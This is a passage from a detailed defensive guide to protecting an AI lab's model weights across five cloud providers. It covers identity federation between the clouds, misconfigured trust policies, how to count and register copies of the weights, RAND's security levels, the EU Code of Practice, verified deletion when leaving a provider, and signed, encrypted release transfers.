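| CoreWeave | OIDC tokens, for object storage | Workload identity and groups | Up to 12 hours | Tokens with one issuer per cluster |

### Where a stored key is still needed

All five providers support federation in both directions, but a lab that uses them will probably still have a few stored secrets.

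According to Oracle's *Token Exchange Grant Type*, a caller requesting a token exchange must authenticate with either an Oracle signature or a registered application's login. A workload on another cloud normally has no Oracle signature, so it will probably need the application's password. A stolen password is less dangerous than a stolen ordinary access key because the thief would also need a token from the trusted issuer.

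On CoreWeave, the federation described above gives access to stored files, but a program on another cloud probably still needs a long-lived access token to create clusters or change settings. This matters most for software that starts jobs on every provider, because it would then hold a powerful CoreWeave secret. Bare-metal servers outside CoreWeave's Kubernetes service have no cluster to issue their tokens, so the lab has to supply a token issuer or store a key.

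Google's support for certificates doesn't always remove the stored secret either. The workload uses a private key to prove that it owns a certificate, and someone can copy that key if it is an ordinary file on the server. The lab can keep the key in a security chip where the hardware allows.

The example lab should limit each remaining secret's permissions to one task, accept the secret only from known networks, and set an alarm for attempts to use it from anywhere else.

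### Twenty links or five

If each of the example lab's five providers accepts tokens directly from the other four, the lab needs 5 × 4 = 20 links. *Federating Trust Perimeters* calls this kind of trust bilateral, because somebody has to register each outside issuer separately with each cloud that accepts its tokens.

Twenty links is the minimum, because AWS has an issuer for each account and CoreWeave has one for each cluster. If the lab used two AWS accounts and two CoreWeave clusters, each of those providers would need eight outgoing links instead of four, for a total of 28. The format of the subject also differs between clouds. Google uses a number, while AWS uses the name of a role. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025), which examines the automated pipelines that build and release software, lists several weaknesses of direct federation: trust rules break when teams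 reorganise their pipelines, cloud providers have little visibility into how customers use federated identities, and no common standard exists across clouds.

Alternatively, the lab can run its own issuer. All five clouds trust that issuer and none needs to trust another cloud, so there are five trust links. The lab can build the issuer on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), an open standard that gives each workload a name and a short-lived document to prove it. SPIRE is the best-known software for running SPIFFE. Red Hat (2026) described using the two to connect programs to storage on the three largest clouds. In *A Multi-Cloud Framework for Zero-Trust Workload Authentication*, Deochake, Murphy and Gearheart (2025) tested a related design, which uses federation and OIDC, in a company-scale Kubernetes environment and reported that it significantly reduced the attack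 surface. So the basic method is practical, although neither source covers protecting files as valuable as model weights.

The lab's issuer also has to verify each workload before it issues a token. SPIRL's *AWS Web Identity Token*, the documentation for a commercial SPIFFE product, describes one way to do this. The workload presents a token from AWS, and the product can build the workload's new name from the account number and labels in that token. The lab needs a similar check for each provider, so it has ten settings in total, five for verifying workloads and five for giving them access. That is half the 20 links needed under direct trust, and the advantage grows with each new provider. A sixth would add ten links under direct trust but only two settings with a lab-run issuer.

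The main danger of this layout is that all five clouds trust one signing key. Anyone who steals it can create a token for any workload and any audience, and every cloud will accept it. The logs on the receiving cloud would show an ordinary exchange. Anyone who can change the issuer's published list of public keys could do the same by adding their own key. With direct trust, the lab has no such key, because each provider guards its own signing key.

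The lab can reduce this risk in several ways:

- It can keep the private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the issuer could still request signatures, but would lose that power once the lab removed them.
- It can run separate issuers for training and serving, so that neither key reaches everything.
- It can compare the issuer's record of the tokens it created with each cloud's record of the tokens it accepted. A token that appears only in the second record is probably forged.
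- It can replace the signing key regularly. AWS and Google can download new public keys from the issuer, but on Oracle, if the lab has entered the key itself as in Oracle's example, someone must update the trust configuration.

A lab-run issuer is also a new point of failure. If it goes down, running servers can keep answering requests using the weights already in memory, but new servers can't get credentials to load the weights.

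### One-way trust

The example lab doesn't need most of the 20 links. Finished weights move from AWS to the serving clouds, and workloads on Google Cloud don't need to read files on Azure. The lab can therefore make trust one-way, so that no serving cloud can obtain credentials for the training cloud.

In this layout, a job on AWS gets short-lived credentials for Google Cloud, Azure and CoreWeave and delivers the weights to each. AWS accepts no tokens from those three providers. For overflow training, another AWS job uses an Oracle credential to deliver files and collect finished checkpoints, so AWS doesn't have to accept Oracle's tokens either. This layout has four links, one fewer than with a lab-run issuer, and adds no signing key to protect.

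The worked example above breaks this rule, because the job on Google receives an AWS credential. To follow the rule, a release job on AWS would instead request a token for Google, and Google would check the account, role and private network in the token. The resulting credential should let the job create new files but not read or delete existing ones.

One-way trust protects what the lab keeps only on AWS, such as unreleased models, the 12 TB training checkpoints and the training code. These may be the lab's most valuable files if its next model is much better than its current one. One-way trust doesn't protect the model already on the serving cloud.

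This design makes the release job more sensitive, because the job can write to every serving cloud. An intruder who controlled it could deliver an altered model, so the lab should sign each weight file with a key the release job can't use, and servers should check that signature before loading the file. The lab also has to deliver weights to a new region before it opens, since servers there can't fetch them from AWS.

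The example lab should enforce the rule at a level above its AWS training accounts. A resource control policy can refuse tokens from every outside issuer, with a narrow exception for any system that must have access, such as the one that releases code. Without this policy, an administrator in a hurry could break the rule by adding a trust policy for a serving cloud.

### Trust policies that leave the subject open

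GitHub, the code-hosting service, uses the same token issuer for many companies. Automated jobs on GitHub can exchange their tokens for cloud credentials, which lets a company release software without storing a key. But a valid token proves only that some job on GitHub requested it. If an AWS role's trust policy checks the issuer and audience but not the subject, a job from anyone's GitHub account can use the role.

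Researchers have found this mistake repeatedly. Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) reported AWS roles that untrusted GitHub jobs could use, including one that belonged to a UK government entity. The abstract of a later talk at the security conference Insomni'hack reported "dozens of vulnerable roles in the wild", but it didn't give the number of roles examined, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it. Security staff at the dating company Tinder had expected to find one or two such roles, and their *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* reported that a missing subject check was the most common fault. *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*, from the security company Wiz, noted that researchers later found the same problem with Terraform Cloud, Microsoft Defender and GitLab.

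A cloud provider's own tools can also write a faulty policy. Datadog Security Labs' *Amplified exposure* (2024) found that Amplify, AWS's tool for building apps, had left some roles open to anyone in the world. The faults affected versions built between July 2018 and January 2024, in some cases only after a customer removed the login feature from a project. AWS fixed the tool in version 12.10.1, according to the vulnerability record that The Stack quotes.

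AWS now refuses to save a trust policy for some shared issuers unless the policy checks the field that distinguishes one customer from another. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* lists 17 such issuers, including GitHub and GitLab. Google's issuer is also shared but isn't on the list, so the example lab can't assume that AWS would reject a policy for its Google jobs if the policy lacked this check. AWS also doesn't apply the rule to older policies until someone edits them.

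The lab can fix this by requiring the exact subject and searching every account for policies written before AWS introduced the check. For GitHub, AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* shows how to limit a role to one branch of one repository. A policy that allows any repository in the lab's GitHub organisation would still let an experimental project reach the weights.

Even an exact subject can become unsafe if it contains a name that someone else could later register. Microsoft changed its advice on this in August 2026, according to *Set up a Flexible Federated identity credential (preview)* (2026) on Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. A flexible credential for GitHub must now also match the permanent number of the repository, its owner or both. A new owner of an old name would have a different number, so the token exchange would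 fail.

Roles that customers create for third-party products have a similar weakness if they don't require an external ID, a value specific to one customer that the outside company must present when it uses the role. The ID prevents someone from tricking the company's product into using one customer's access on behalf of another. Datadog found that 2% of these roles didn't require one, according to ITPro's *Organizations warned of the dangers of ‘long-lived’ cloud credentials*. The lab should require an external ID for every vendor that has a role in its accounts.

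### Tokens accepted for the wrong audience

On AWS, the confusing "aud" condition is the most likely cause of this problem for Google tokens. On Azure, the audience is less useful for distinguishing recipients, because Microsoft tells customers to use the same fixed value for Azure's identity service. If two Azure applications trust the same issuer and subject, a token the workload requests for one also works for the other.

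The example lab should use a different audience for each receiving cloud and check the audience there. On AWS, the lab can also stop each role from requesting tokens for any other audience. On Azure, the lab should give each application its own outside workload identity, so that the subject limits where a token is accepted, as the audience does elsewhere.

The lab should test tokens that ought to fail. It could add an attempt to its hourly storage tests in which the correct workload presents a token with the wrong audience. If the exchange succeeds, the receiving cloud isn't checking the audience.

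### Chains of trust that nobody drew

A lab can approve two links between clouds that are each reasonable but together expose the weights. Suppose a CoreWeave job may upload logs to Google Cloud, and a Google serving job may read weights on AWS. If the CoreWeave job's Google role can also start jobs under the serving job's identity, an intruder on CoreWeave can reach the AWS weights through Google. CoreWeave doesn't appear in any AWS trust policy, so a reviewer who looked only at AWS would miss the route.

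With all 20 direct links, any two clouds have one direct route between them and 15 indirect routes through one or more of the other three. Not every indirect route would work, because each step also needs suitable permissions on the intermediate cloud. But a lab can't rule these routes out by reviewing each link separately.

To find these routes, the lab should draw a single map of all its workload identities, with an arrow from each one to every identity it can obtain, including any identity it can start a job under. A program can then list everything reachable from each serving cloud. The example lab should have no path from a serving cloud to the AWS training accounts. The lab should repeat the check whenever someone changes a trust policy or a role.

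If a workload enters AWS through federation and then requests an outgoing token, AWS can include the name of the original identity provider in that token, and the next cloud can refuse tokens with that field. AWS also limits a session to one hour when a workload uses one role to assume another, according to AWS documentation quoted on its support forum. The limit doesn't apply to credentials from other providers, so a chain that leaves AWS can continue for longer.

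### Credentials that outlive revocation

Turning off federation stops new token exchanges but doesn't cancel tokens a thief already has. Disabling AWS's outgoing tokens doesn't affect those already issued, according to AWS's *DisableOutboundWebIdentityFederation*. Similarly, if a lab disables a provider in its Google identity pool, existing tokens still grant access, according to the documentation for Pulumi, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure.

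The delays can add up. Suppose a thief gets a one-hour AWS token just before the lab disables AWS's outgoing tokens. Just before the token expires, the thief exchanges it on CoreWeave for a storage key that lasts 12 hours. The thief could have access for almost 13 hours after the lab thought it had cut the thief off.

Shortening token lifetimes to five minutes and credential lifetimes to 15 minutes would end access within 20 minutes. But a thief copying at 10 gigabits per second could still take 1.5 TB in that time, three-quarters of the example lab's weights.

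In an emergency, the lab should therefore start at the weight store, either by denying the stolen identity permission to read the file or by disabling the decryption key. The cloud checks these permissions on each new request, so although changes can take a little time to spread, they work much faster than waiting for credentials to expire. The lab can then remove the trust policy on the receiving cloud and, last, turn off the issuer. It should rehearse the sequence on all five providers and measure how long a test credential keeps working on each.

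## Counting the copies of a model

In an emergency, the example lab would start at the weight store, so it needs to know where all its weight stores are. Engineers and automated systems copy the weights for ordinary reasons, such as opening a new Region, running on a different chip or recovering from a crash. With one model on sale and another in training, the lab has 24 copies on disk by the count below, and more than a thousand in memory.

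### What counts as a copy

A copy of a model is any set of data that would let a competent engineer run the model, or something nearly as capable, without anything else from the lab. The file's name, format and purpose don't matter.

| Item | Is it a copy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | Yes | It contains the weights, and a thief can discard the rest |
| Version converted for another chip | Yes | It has the same numbers in a different arrangement |
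| Compressed version | Yes | It runs nearly as well |
| Backup | Yes | It is complete, and its administrators may be different people |
| Cache on servers' disks | Yes, if the servers together have the whole model | Someone who controls those servers can reassemble it |
| Live copy split over many accelerators | One copy for each complete set | A single accelerator has only a fragment |
| Encrypted file with its key elsewhere | Yes, but a locked one | It works only for someone who can get the key |
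| Fine-tuned variant | Yes, if the file contains all the weights | It is the same model with small changes |
| Smaller model trained on this model's answers | No | It has its own weights, though it may imitate the original well |

Engineers compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the example lab's 2 TB model takes up 0.5 TB. The research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed more than 30 experts about protecting model weights, noted that 4-bit versions perform decently, so a lab should assume that a thief would copy only four bits of each weight. RAND also warned that the theft of just a quarter of the weights might be dangerous if the model is a mixture of experts, which divides its weights into groups and uses only some of them for each piece of text. It therefore suggests treating the weights as at most a tenth of their actual size. For the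 example lab, this means that any unexplained file of 200 GB or more is worth checking.

A live copy is also split into fragments. The example lab needs four servers with eight GPUs each to run one replica, the smallest group of machines that can answer requests on its own. Each GPU holds about 62.5 gigabytes of the weights, and each server holds a quarter of them. The four servers count as one copy. Whether one server's quarter would be useful to a thief depends on how the software divides the model. If every GPU holds a thin slice of every part, a thief would probably need the weights from all four servers.

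An administrator can make an encrypted copy of the weights usable by adding a user to the key's policy, without changing the file. The lab should therefore list encrypted copies too, and record which key opens each one and who controls that key.

Fine-tuned variants can multiply copies quickly if a lab saves all the weights again for each one. Ten variants saved this way are ten copies and take up 20 TB. A lab can instead save only a small file of adjustments for each variant, called an adapter, which the software applies to the original. Adapters are useless without the original, so they don't count as copies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary set of rules for companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI), treats fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model, specifically including advanced versions with few or no safety measures,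 which labs often make for testing. These may be the most useful copies to a thief, who wouldn't have to remove the model's refusals.

### The example lab's inventory

The count depends on how the lab works, so it needs some assumptions:

- The lab has one model on sale and is training its successor, which is the same size.
- It serves from three Regions on AWS, two on Google Cloud, two on Azure and one on CoreWeave.
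- It uses both Trainium and Nvidia chips in each AWS Region, and one type of chip everywhere else. Each Region stores one 2 TB file for each type of chip.
- On AWS it also keeps a master release file, a backup in a separate account, the final checkpoint of the model on sale and the five latest checkpoints of its successor.
- Oracle runs an overflow job that trains the model on sale further. It has the file the job started from and the job's three latest checkpoints.
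- The disk caches of the CoreWeave servers together hold one complete copy.
- The lab keeps no older releases, compressed versions or full fine-tuned variants, and it doesn't sell the model through a service that a provider runs.

Cloud storage services also keep several physical duplicates of each file in case a disk fails. These count as one copy in the table because the same permissions and encryption key cover all of them.

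| Provider | Serving files | Other files | Copies at rest | Size at rest | Live copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 3 Regions × 2 chip types = 6 | Master file, backup, 6 checkpoints | 14 | 88 TB | 400 serving, 100 training |
| Google Cloud | 2 | None | 2 | 4 TB | 250 serving |
| Azure | 2 | None | 2 | 4 TB | 150 serving |
| CoreWeave | 1 | Disk cache | 2 | 4 TB | 200 serving |
| Oracle Cloud | None | Starting file, 3 checkpoints | 4 | 38 TB | 20 training |
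| Total | 11 | 13 | 24 | 138 TB | 1,120 |

The numbers of live copies in the table are also assumptions. The lab runs 1,000 serving replicas, each a complete live copy. Training runs have live copies too, because they usually divide their machines into groups that each hold a full set of weights and work on different text. The assumed numbers are 100 groups on AWS and 20 on Oracle.

A thousand replicas would fill 32,000 H100 GPUs, which is a modest number for a frontier lab. The GPUs that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1 could hold nearly 7,000 replicas of the example lab's model if they were all H100s.

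Copies at rest and live copies increase for different reasons:

| Change | Extra copies at rest | Extra live copies |
|---|---|---|
| New provider with two Regions and one chip type | 2 | One per replica it runs |
| New AWS Region | 2 | One per replica it runs |
| Third chip type in every AWS Region | 3 | None, if it replaces existing replicas |
| Previous release kept in every Region for emergencies | 11 | None |
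| Fine-tuned variant saved in full and served everywhere | 11 | One per replica it runs |
| Twice as many customers in the same Regions | None | About 1,000 |

The number of weight files grows with each provider, Region and chip type the lab adds, and the number of live copies grows with customer demand. The lab can store fewer files by converting the weights for each chip when a server loads them. This would remove three files on AWS, but new servers would take longer to start. Selling the model through Bedrock would add copies in the accounts AWS runs in each Region, and the lab can't list those copies.

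A live copy is split across the memory of several machines and disappears when they shut down, so it is harder to steal than a file. But disabling the encryption key doesn't affect a live copy, so the lab has to shut down the replica to remove that copy.

### Do more copies mean more risk?

A thief needs only one copy, so each extra copy seems to add risk. How much it adds depends on whether the chances of theft are independent across copies. Suppose that a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing the model from any given provider. This figure and the others below are invented.

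```
one provider:                               2%
five providers, independent:                1 − 0.98^5         ≈ 9.6%
five providers, one shared cause:           2%
five providers, half shared:                1 − 0.99 × 0.99^5  ≈ 5.9%
four providers at 1% and one at 10%:        1 − 0.99^4 × 0.90  ≈ 13.5%
```

The model stays safe only if all five providers avoid a theft. Each has a 98% chance of avoiding one, so if thefts at different providers are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 9.6%, almost five times the 2% chance with a single provider.

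In the shared-cause case, every theft would come from one event that exposes the weights at all five providers. For example, if the lab runs its own token issuer, a thief who steals the signing key could read the weights at any provider. Adding a provider then doesn't raise the risk of theft, because the thief can already get the weights from the others. The half-shared case splits each provider's 2% roughly evenly between a common cause and the provider's own failures. Most labs are probably somewhere in this range, since their providers have different staff and buildings but the lab's own administrators and software often have access to all of them.

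In the last case, most of the risk comes from the provider with a 10% chance of theft. Leaving that provider would reduce the lab's total chance of theft from 13.5% to 3.9%. Leaving one of the four better providers would reduce it only to 12.7%.

These calculations count providers rather than copies. If each of the 24 copies at rest had an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be 38%, and for 1,000 live copies it would be almost 100%. Those figures are unrealistic because the copies aren't independent. The same login system, administrators and software protect all 400 serving replicas on AWS, so a thief could probably enter either many of them or none.

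#### Copies differ in value

The calculations treat every theft as equally bad. Suppose that losing the model on sale costs the lab 1 unit and losing its unreleased successor costs 10. If both are only on AWS, the expected yearly loss is 2% of 11, or 0.22 units. If the lab also puts the model on sale with four other independent providers while keeping the successor only on AWS, the chance of some theft nearly quintuples, but the expected loss rises by only about a third, to about 0.30. If the lab put the successor on all five providers too, the expected loss would be about 1.06.

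Where a lab keeps its unreleased models therefore matters more than how many copies it has of a model already on sale. A lab could still reasonably worry more about the model on sale if that model has dangerous capabilities, because its theft may harm the public much more than it harms the lab.

#### Nobody can measure the figures

There is no public record of the yearly rate of weight theft at each provider, and a lab couldn't learn the rate by waiting. If the true rate were 2% a year at each provider, a lab with five independent providers would have a 36% chance of going ten years without a theft, and it might not notice a theft that did occur. RAND counted only one or arguably two known leaks of a leading model by 2024, which excludes any leaks that nobody discovered. RAND also asked its experts how feasible each type of attack was for each class of attacker, which is more useful for planning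 than a single made-up probability.

A lab can still use the calculations to compare arrangements without exact numbers. It can see that a common signing key links the risks at different providers, or that one poorly secured provider can add more risk than four well-secured ones combined.

#### One busy copy may be worse than several quiet ones

The software that fetches the main serving file runs on hundreds of machines that process text from strangers, and engineers change it often. A backup may have no regular readers. If the serving file has a 3% yearly chance of theft and each of three backups has a 0.2% chance, deleting all three backups removes about 0.6 percentage points of risk, while halving the risk to the serving file removes 1.5.

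Copies that are rarely read are also easier to monitor. On a busy store, a thief's read looks much like the legitimate ones, while any read of a backup outside a planned test is suspicious. A lab loses this advantage if it forgets that the backup exists, because nobody will have set an alarm on it. RAND describes using the same idea to make a decoy, where a lab leaves a fake copy of the weights in a place nobody has a reason to open and sets an alarm on it. Many of its experts thought such decoys ineffective.

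Another copy of a model's weights adds risk when it brings new people, software or credentials that could expose the model. Otherwise it usually adds little. For example, a second file in an AWS account that already has one adds little risk if the same role reads both. A single file at a new GPU cloud adds only one line to the inventory, but it makes the model's security depend on another company's staff, management network and patching schedule.

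### What RAND recommends

RAND describes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Its rules on copies become stricter from the second level onwards:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rule on copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional opportunists, but not insiders | Keep weights on servers only, and either prevent copies that break the security rules or regularly search for them |
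| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places, and have several people approve each new full copy |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Keep weights only in protected set-ups, physically separate from everything else |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the strongest states | Keep all weights not in production use on a completely isolated network |

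RAND calls it critical, even at level 2, to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. RAND notes that a thief can steal the weights from one extra, less secure copy even if the rest of the lab's security is comprehensive.

RAND's recommendations allow more than one copy. At level 3, a lab may have separate copies for training, research and production, as long as employees can't simply make another. At level 4, it can have several protected set-ups, each with a copy and each as large as a data centre. RAND mainly advises keeping copies in few kinds of places that all meet the same standard. The example lab's 1,000 live copies could comply if they ran in a few well-protected data centres, while its single CoreWeave file wouldn't comply if the protection there were weaker than the level requires.

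At level 3, a senior executive, such as the head of security, has to be among those who approve a new full copy, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one. The approval rule is practical for files because one approval can cover a fixed number of copies. The example lab could approve the 11 serving files of a new release together. Replicas start and stop all day, so for live copies the lab would need something like an approved maximum for each cluster.

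Other rules at level 3 are harder to reconcile with renting from five providers. RAND says no third-party service should have access to the weights. Read literally, this rules out selling a model through Bedrock, where AWS runs the serving software. RAND also recommends using a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud, instead of the standard service. For level 4, it suspects ordinary cloud services won't be enough, and it rejects any that don't keep the lab's hardware in at least a separate room.

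Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND's later work hasn't replaced the advice on copies. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the same security levels to the methods that labs use to build models. They note that these methods spread through code, documents and conversations, while a lab can put weights on a few secured servers. They also note that weights can reveal some of the methods, so each extra copy exposes a little of the research too.

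### The EU's register of stored weights

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide the most capable models, and the Code of Practice is one way to meet those duties. In the part on "unreleased model parameters", companies that sign the Code commit to being able to account for every stored copy through "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". They also commit to alerts when somebody copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage, and to decrypting weights only into memory that doesn't keep its contents.

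The Code's security rules seem to cover models already on sale, although *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, describes them as rules for "unreleased models", which could suggest that they stop applying when a model goes on sale. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the Code, commits companies to continuing security measures until a model's weights are available for public download or the company has securely deleted them. On that reading, a model such as Claude, which customers can use but can't download, still has unreleased parameters. The example lab should register both its model on sale and the successor it is training.

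It is also unclear whether the registry should include live copies, meaning those loaded in memory. It covers places where weights are "stored", which suggests copies on disk, but decrypted weights in memory count as "temporary storage" in a neighbouring item. The example lab could satisfy either reading by registering each file, and by registering each serving or training cluster once with the maximum number of replicas it may run.

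Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. That report also compares the signatory's security with relevant guidance, and the Code names RAND's report as an example. Models weaker than one whose weights are already public are exempt.

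Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the European Commission had confirmed the Code as an official way to comply, and that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had signed while Meta had declined. Kroet (2025) listed Amazon and Microsoft among the first 26 signatories. The signatories' commitments presumably concern the models they provide themselves, so Amazon's signature doesn't clearly oblige it to help Anthropic list the copies of Claude on Bedrock. A lab that wants this information should require it in the contract.

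Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the law behind the Code, by demanding documents, examining models and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and some concerned model security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Code was still current in late October, when the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted its rules on who inside a company manages risk.

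Britain has a broader voluntary code. According to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the code includes keeping a full inventory of AI assets and giving confidential weights proportionate protection. The summary doesn't mention a register of copies, but an inventory that left them out would be of little use.

The register will omit any copy that the lab's search misses. The usual way to find duplicate files is to compare fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. A converted, compressed or encrypted copy has a different fingerprint, so the example lab should also search every account for large files and groups of files, including backups and old versions. Each entry in the register should record the model version, the location, who has custody, the key, who approved the copy and when the lab will delete it.

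### Showing that a departing provider holds nothing

When a lab leaves a provider, it needs to delete the files it knows about and then, which is harder, get evidence that nothing else remains on machines it no longer controls. With a notice period like the one in Anthropic's SpaceX contract, the lab would have 90 days to do both. Under the EU Code, the lab must protect a model until it has securely deleted the weights, even if the contract ends first. The Code's glossary doesn't define secure deletion.

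Suppose the example lab leaves CoreWeave. It first stops sending new releases and moves customers to other providers. It then compares its register with CoreWeave's list of the lab's storage, servers and backups. Any item that appears on only one list needs an explanation before anyone deletes it, because it may be a copy that nobody approved.

| What CoreWeave has | What removes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
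| 200 live copies on 800 servers | The lab shuts down the replicas, and CoreWeave overwrites the memory | Cluster logs and CoreWeave's cleaning record for each server |
| Disk cache | CoreWeave securely erases the drives | Erasure record for each drive's serial number |
| Stored 2 TB file | The lab deletes it, with any old versions, and destroys its key | Storage log and key log |
| Drives that CoreWeave removed for repair during the contract | CoreWeave erases or destroys them | Disposal records |
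| Backups that CoreWeave made | CoreWeave deletes them | Written statement, ideally checked by an auditor |

If the lab prepared in advance, it can produce the evidence for the stored file largely by itself. Once the lab has encrypted a file, destroying every copy of the key makes all remaining encrypted copies unreadable. Security engineers call this cryptographic erasure, and it is the only step here that works on duplicates and backups the lab never knew about.

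Cryptographic erasure works only if the lab encrypted the file before it reached the provider's disks, or supplied the provider with a key that only the lab keeps. Each provider also needs its own key. If the example lab used one key for all five providers, destroying it would lock the lab out of its own serving files everywhere else. Nobody can have copied the key earlier, and the provider must not have written the decrypted weights to disk. Cloud key services can also delay erasure. AWS makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a key, although they can disable it immediately.

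For the servers, the lab depends on the provider's records, and a certificate that covers "all customer data" in one sentence is weak evidence. A list of serial numbers is better, because the lab can check it against the servers it rented. All 800 servers should appear on the list, along with every replacement. Drives removed during repairs are likely to be missing, since a failed drive may have left the building months earlier. RAND lists discarded storage devices that nobody wiped as an easy, low-risk opening for attackers. The lab should collect these records before it makes the final payment, while it still has leverage.

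The lab must also remove the provider from its trust policies and delete the storage keys and roles it created there. Otherwise a program on the old provider could still obtain credentials for another cloud. A final test from outside should confirm that the old addresses no longer return the file and the old identities no longer work.

If the provider runs the model itself, as AWS does on Bedrock, the lab can't delete the copies. The lab therefore needs a contract that sets a deadline for deletion and lets an independent auditor check that the provider met it.

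At level 4, RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware creates the key to the weights and never releases it. This would make departures easier to verify because, if it works, the provider's disks never hold the weights in a form its staff could read. RAND warned in 2024 that the confidential computing then available for GPUs was not ready for production and didn't protect against physical attacks, so a lab should check what its provider's current chips can do before relying on them.

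This process would not recover a copy that somebody stole before the lab left the provider. The lab should ask the provider for its staff access logs for the whole contract and keep them, because it may learn of a theft long after the servers have gone to another customer.

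## Moving weights between clouds and training across them

Five of the example lab's 11 serving files are on Google Cloud, Azure and CoreWeave, and all five came from AWS. The lab repeats those transfers for each new release, so it regularly sends a complete model out of its training cloud, which a thief would also want to do. The release procedure has to let the authorised copy through without leaving the same route open to anyone else.

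### One release from AWS to Google Cloud

Suppose the lab wants to serve a new version of its model from one Google Cloud region. It first files a request naming the model version, the destination bucket, the number of copies and an expiry time. Two people who administer neither account must approve it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar check for employees who need access to weights. They authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. For a release, the lab should give the permission to a program, so that no engineer handles the file. Approval protects against one stolen login or one dishonest employee. It does little if the approvers agree to everything, although a request that names one bucket limits the damage.

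The release job then converts the weights into the format that the Google machines need. Conversion changes the file's fingerprint, so the lab can't check the result against the original checkpoint's fingerprint. Instead, the lab can run the conversion on two machines with different administrators and compare the outputs. If the software always produces the same output from the same input, the fingerprints should match, and an intruder trying to substitute an altered model would have to control both machines.

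Next, the job encrypts the file for one named destination. It generates a random key, encrypts the 2 TB with it, and encrypts that key with a second key that only the serving workload in the chosen Region may use. If the file reaches the wrong bucket or someone copies it on the way, it stays encrypted. Someone who obtains the key for Google can't open the files for Azure or CoreWeave. This step also makes cryptographic erasure possible when the lab leaves a provider. Encryption doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the release job, because the job handles the weights before encrypting them.

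A separate signing service reads the finished files, calculates their fingerprints itself and signs a list:

```
model:        release 7, format for Google machines
destination:  weight store, Google Cloud, Region A
contents:     2,000 encrypted pieces of 1 GB, with a fingerprint for each
              fingerprint of the whole model once decrypted
approved by:  two named people
valid until:  six hours after approval
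```

The release job can't use the signing key, so it can't change a piece after this point without causing a mismatch. The release number stops someone from passing off an older model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, as the new one. Listing the pieces separately also lets the lab resend one damaged gigabyte without repeating the whole transfer.

For the transfer, the job uses its short-lived, write-only Google credential. The lab's firewall opens a fast route to the one destination and closes it when the approval expires. An intruder who takes over the job when no transfer is approved therefore has neither a working credential nor an open route.

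When the files arrive, a program on Google's cloud checks the signature, the fingerprint of every piece and the number of pieces. It works on the encrypted files, so it doesn't need the key. This check catches damaged, missing or substituted pieces in the destination bucket, and servers load the new version only after it passes. Each group of servers then compares the decrypted weights with the last fingerprint on the list, which catches faults in decryption or in a server's cache.

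Finally, the lab deletes the leftover files. If the job writes every encrypted file to disk before sending it, a release to all three outside serving clouds leaves five extra 2 TB files on AWS, as well as the unencrypted conversions. A failed attempt may leave more, because some storage services keep the pieces of an unfinished upload until someone deletes them. A thief would need the key to use the encrypted leftovers, but the unencrypted ones are as useful to a thief as the serving file, and they are on machines that were not meant to store weights. The lab should close the release only when a search of both accounts finds only the copies named in the approval.

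### The links between clouds

The file can travel over the public internet, a leased private connection or a direct connection that two clouds operate together.

Over the internet, the release job normally uses TLS, the encryption that also protects websites. TLS protects the data between the job and Google's storage service. Network operators in between can't see the contents, but they can see the addresses, the timing and the amount of data, which is enough to tell them when a lab releases a model.

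A leased connection runs from one cloud's network to the other's through a shared building or a carrier. According to InfoQ (2026), customers who connect Azure to AWS or Google Cloud this way must manage the routing themselves, through a shared building or a company such as Megaport or Equinix. The traffic avoids the internet but isn't necessarily encrypted. *Announcing Cross-Cloud Interconnect* (Google Cloud, 2023) described an option for Google's leased connections called MACsec, which encrypts data between two neighbouring network devices. Google presented it as protection for the "first mile/last mile" between the customer and Google, so the lab has to ask whether the rest of the route is encrypted.

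Cloud providers now sell direct connections to each other's clouds. AWS and Google Cloud launched theirs in late 2025, and it became generally available in April 2026 (AWS, 2026), with Azure due to join later in the year. Oracle already had managed connections with Azure and Google Cloud. The link between AWS and Google has MACsec encryption on by default, and according to AWS's user guide, the devices carry customer traffic only while the encryption session is active. If encryption fails, the link stops carrying traffic rather than sending it unencrypted. The lab shouldn't assume that the Oracle links have the same default.

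| Route | What it encrypts | Who can see more than encrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet with TLS | The whole journey to the storage service | The storage provider, on arrival |
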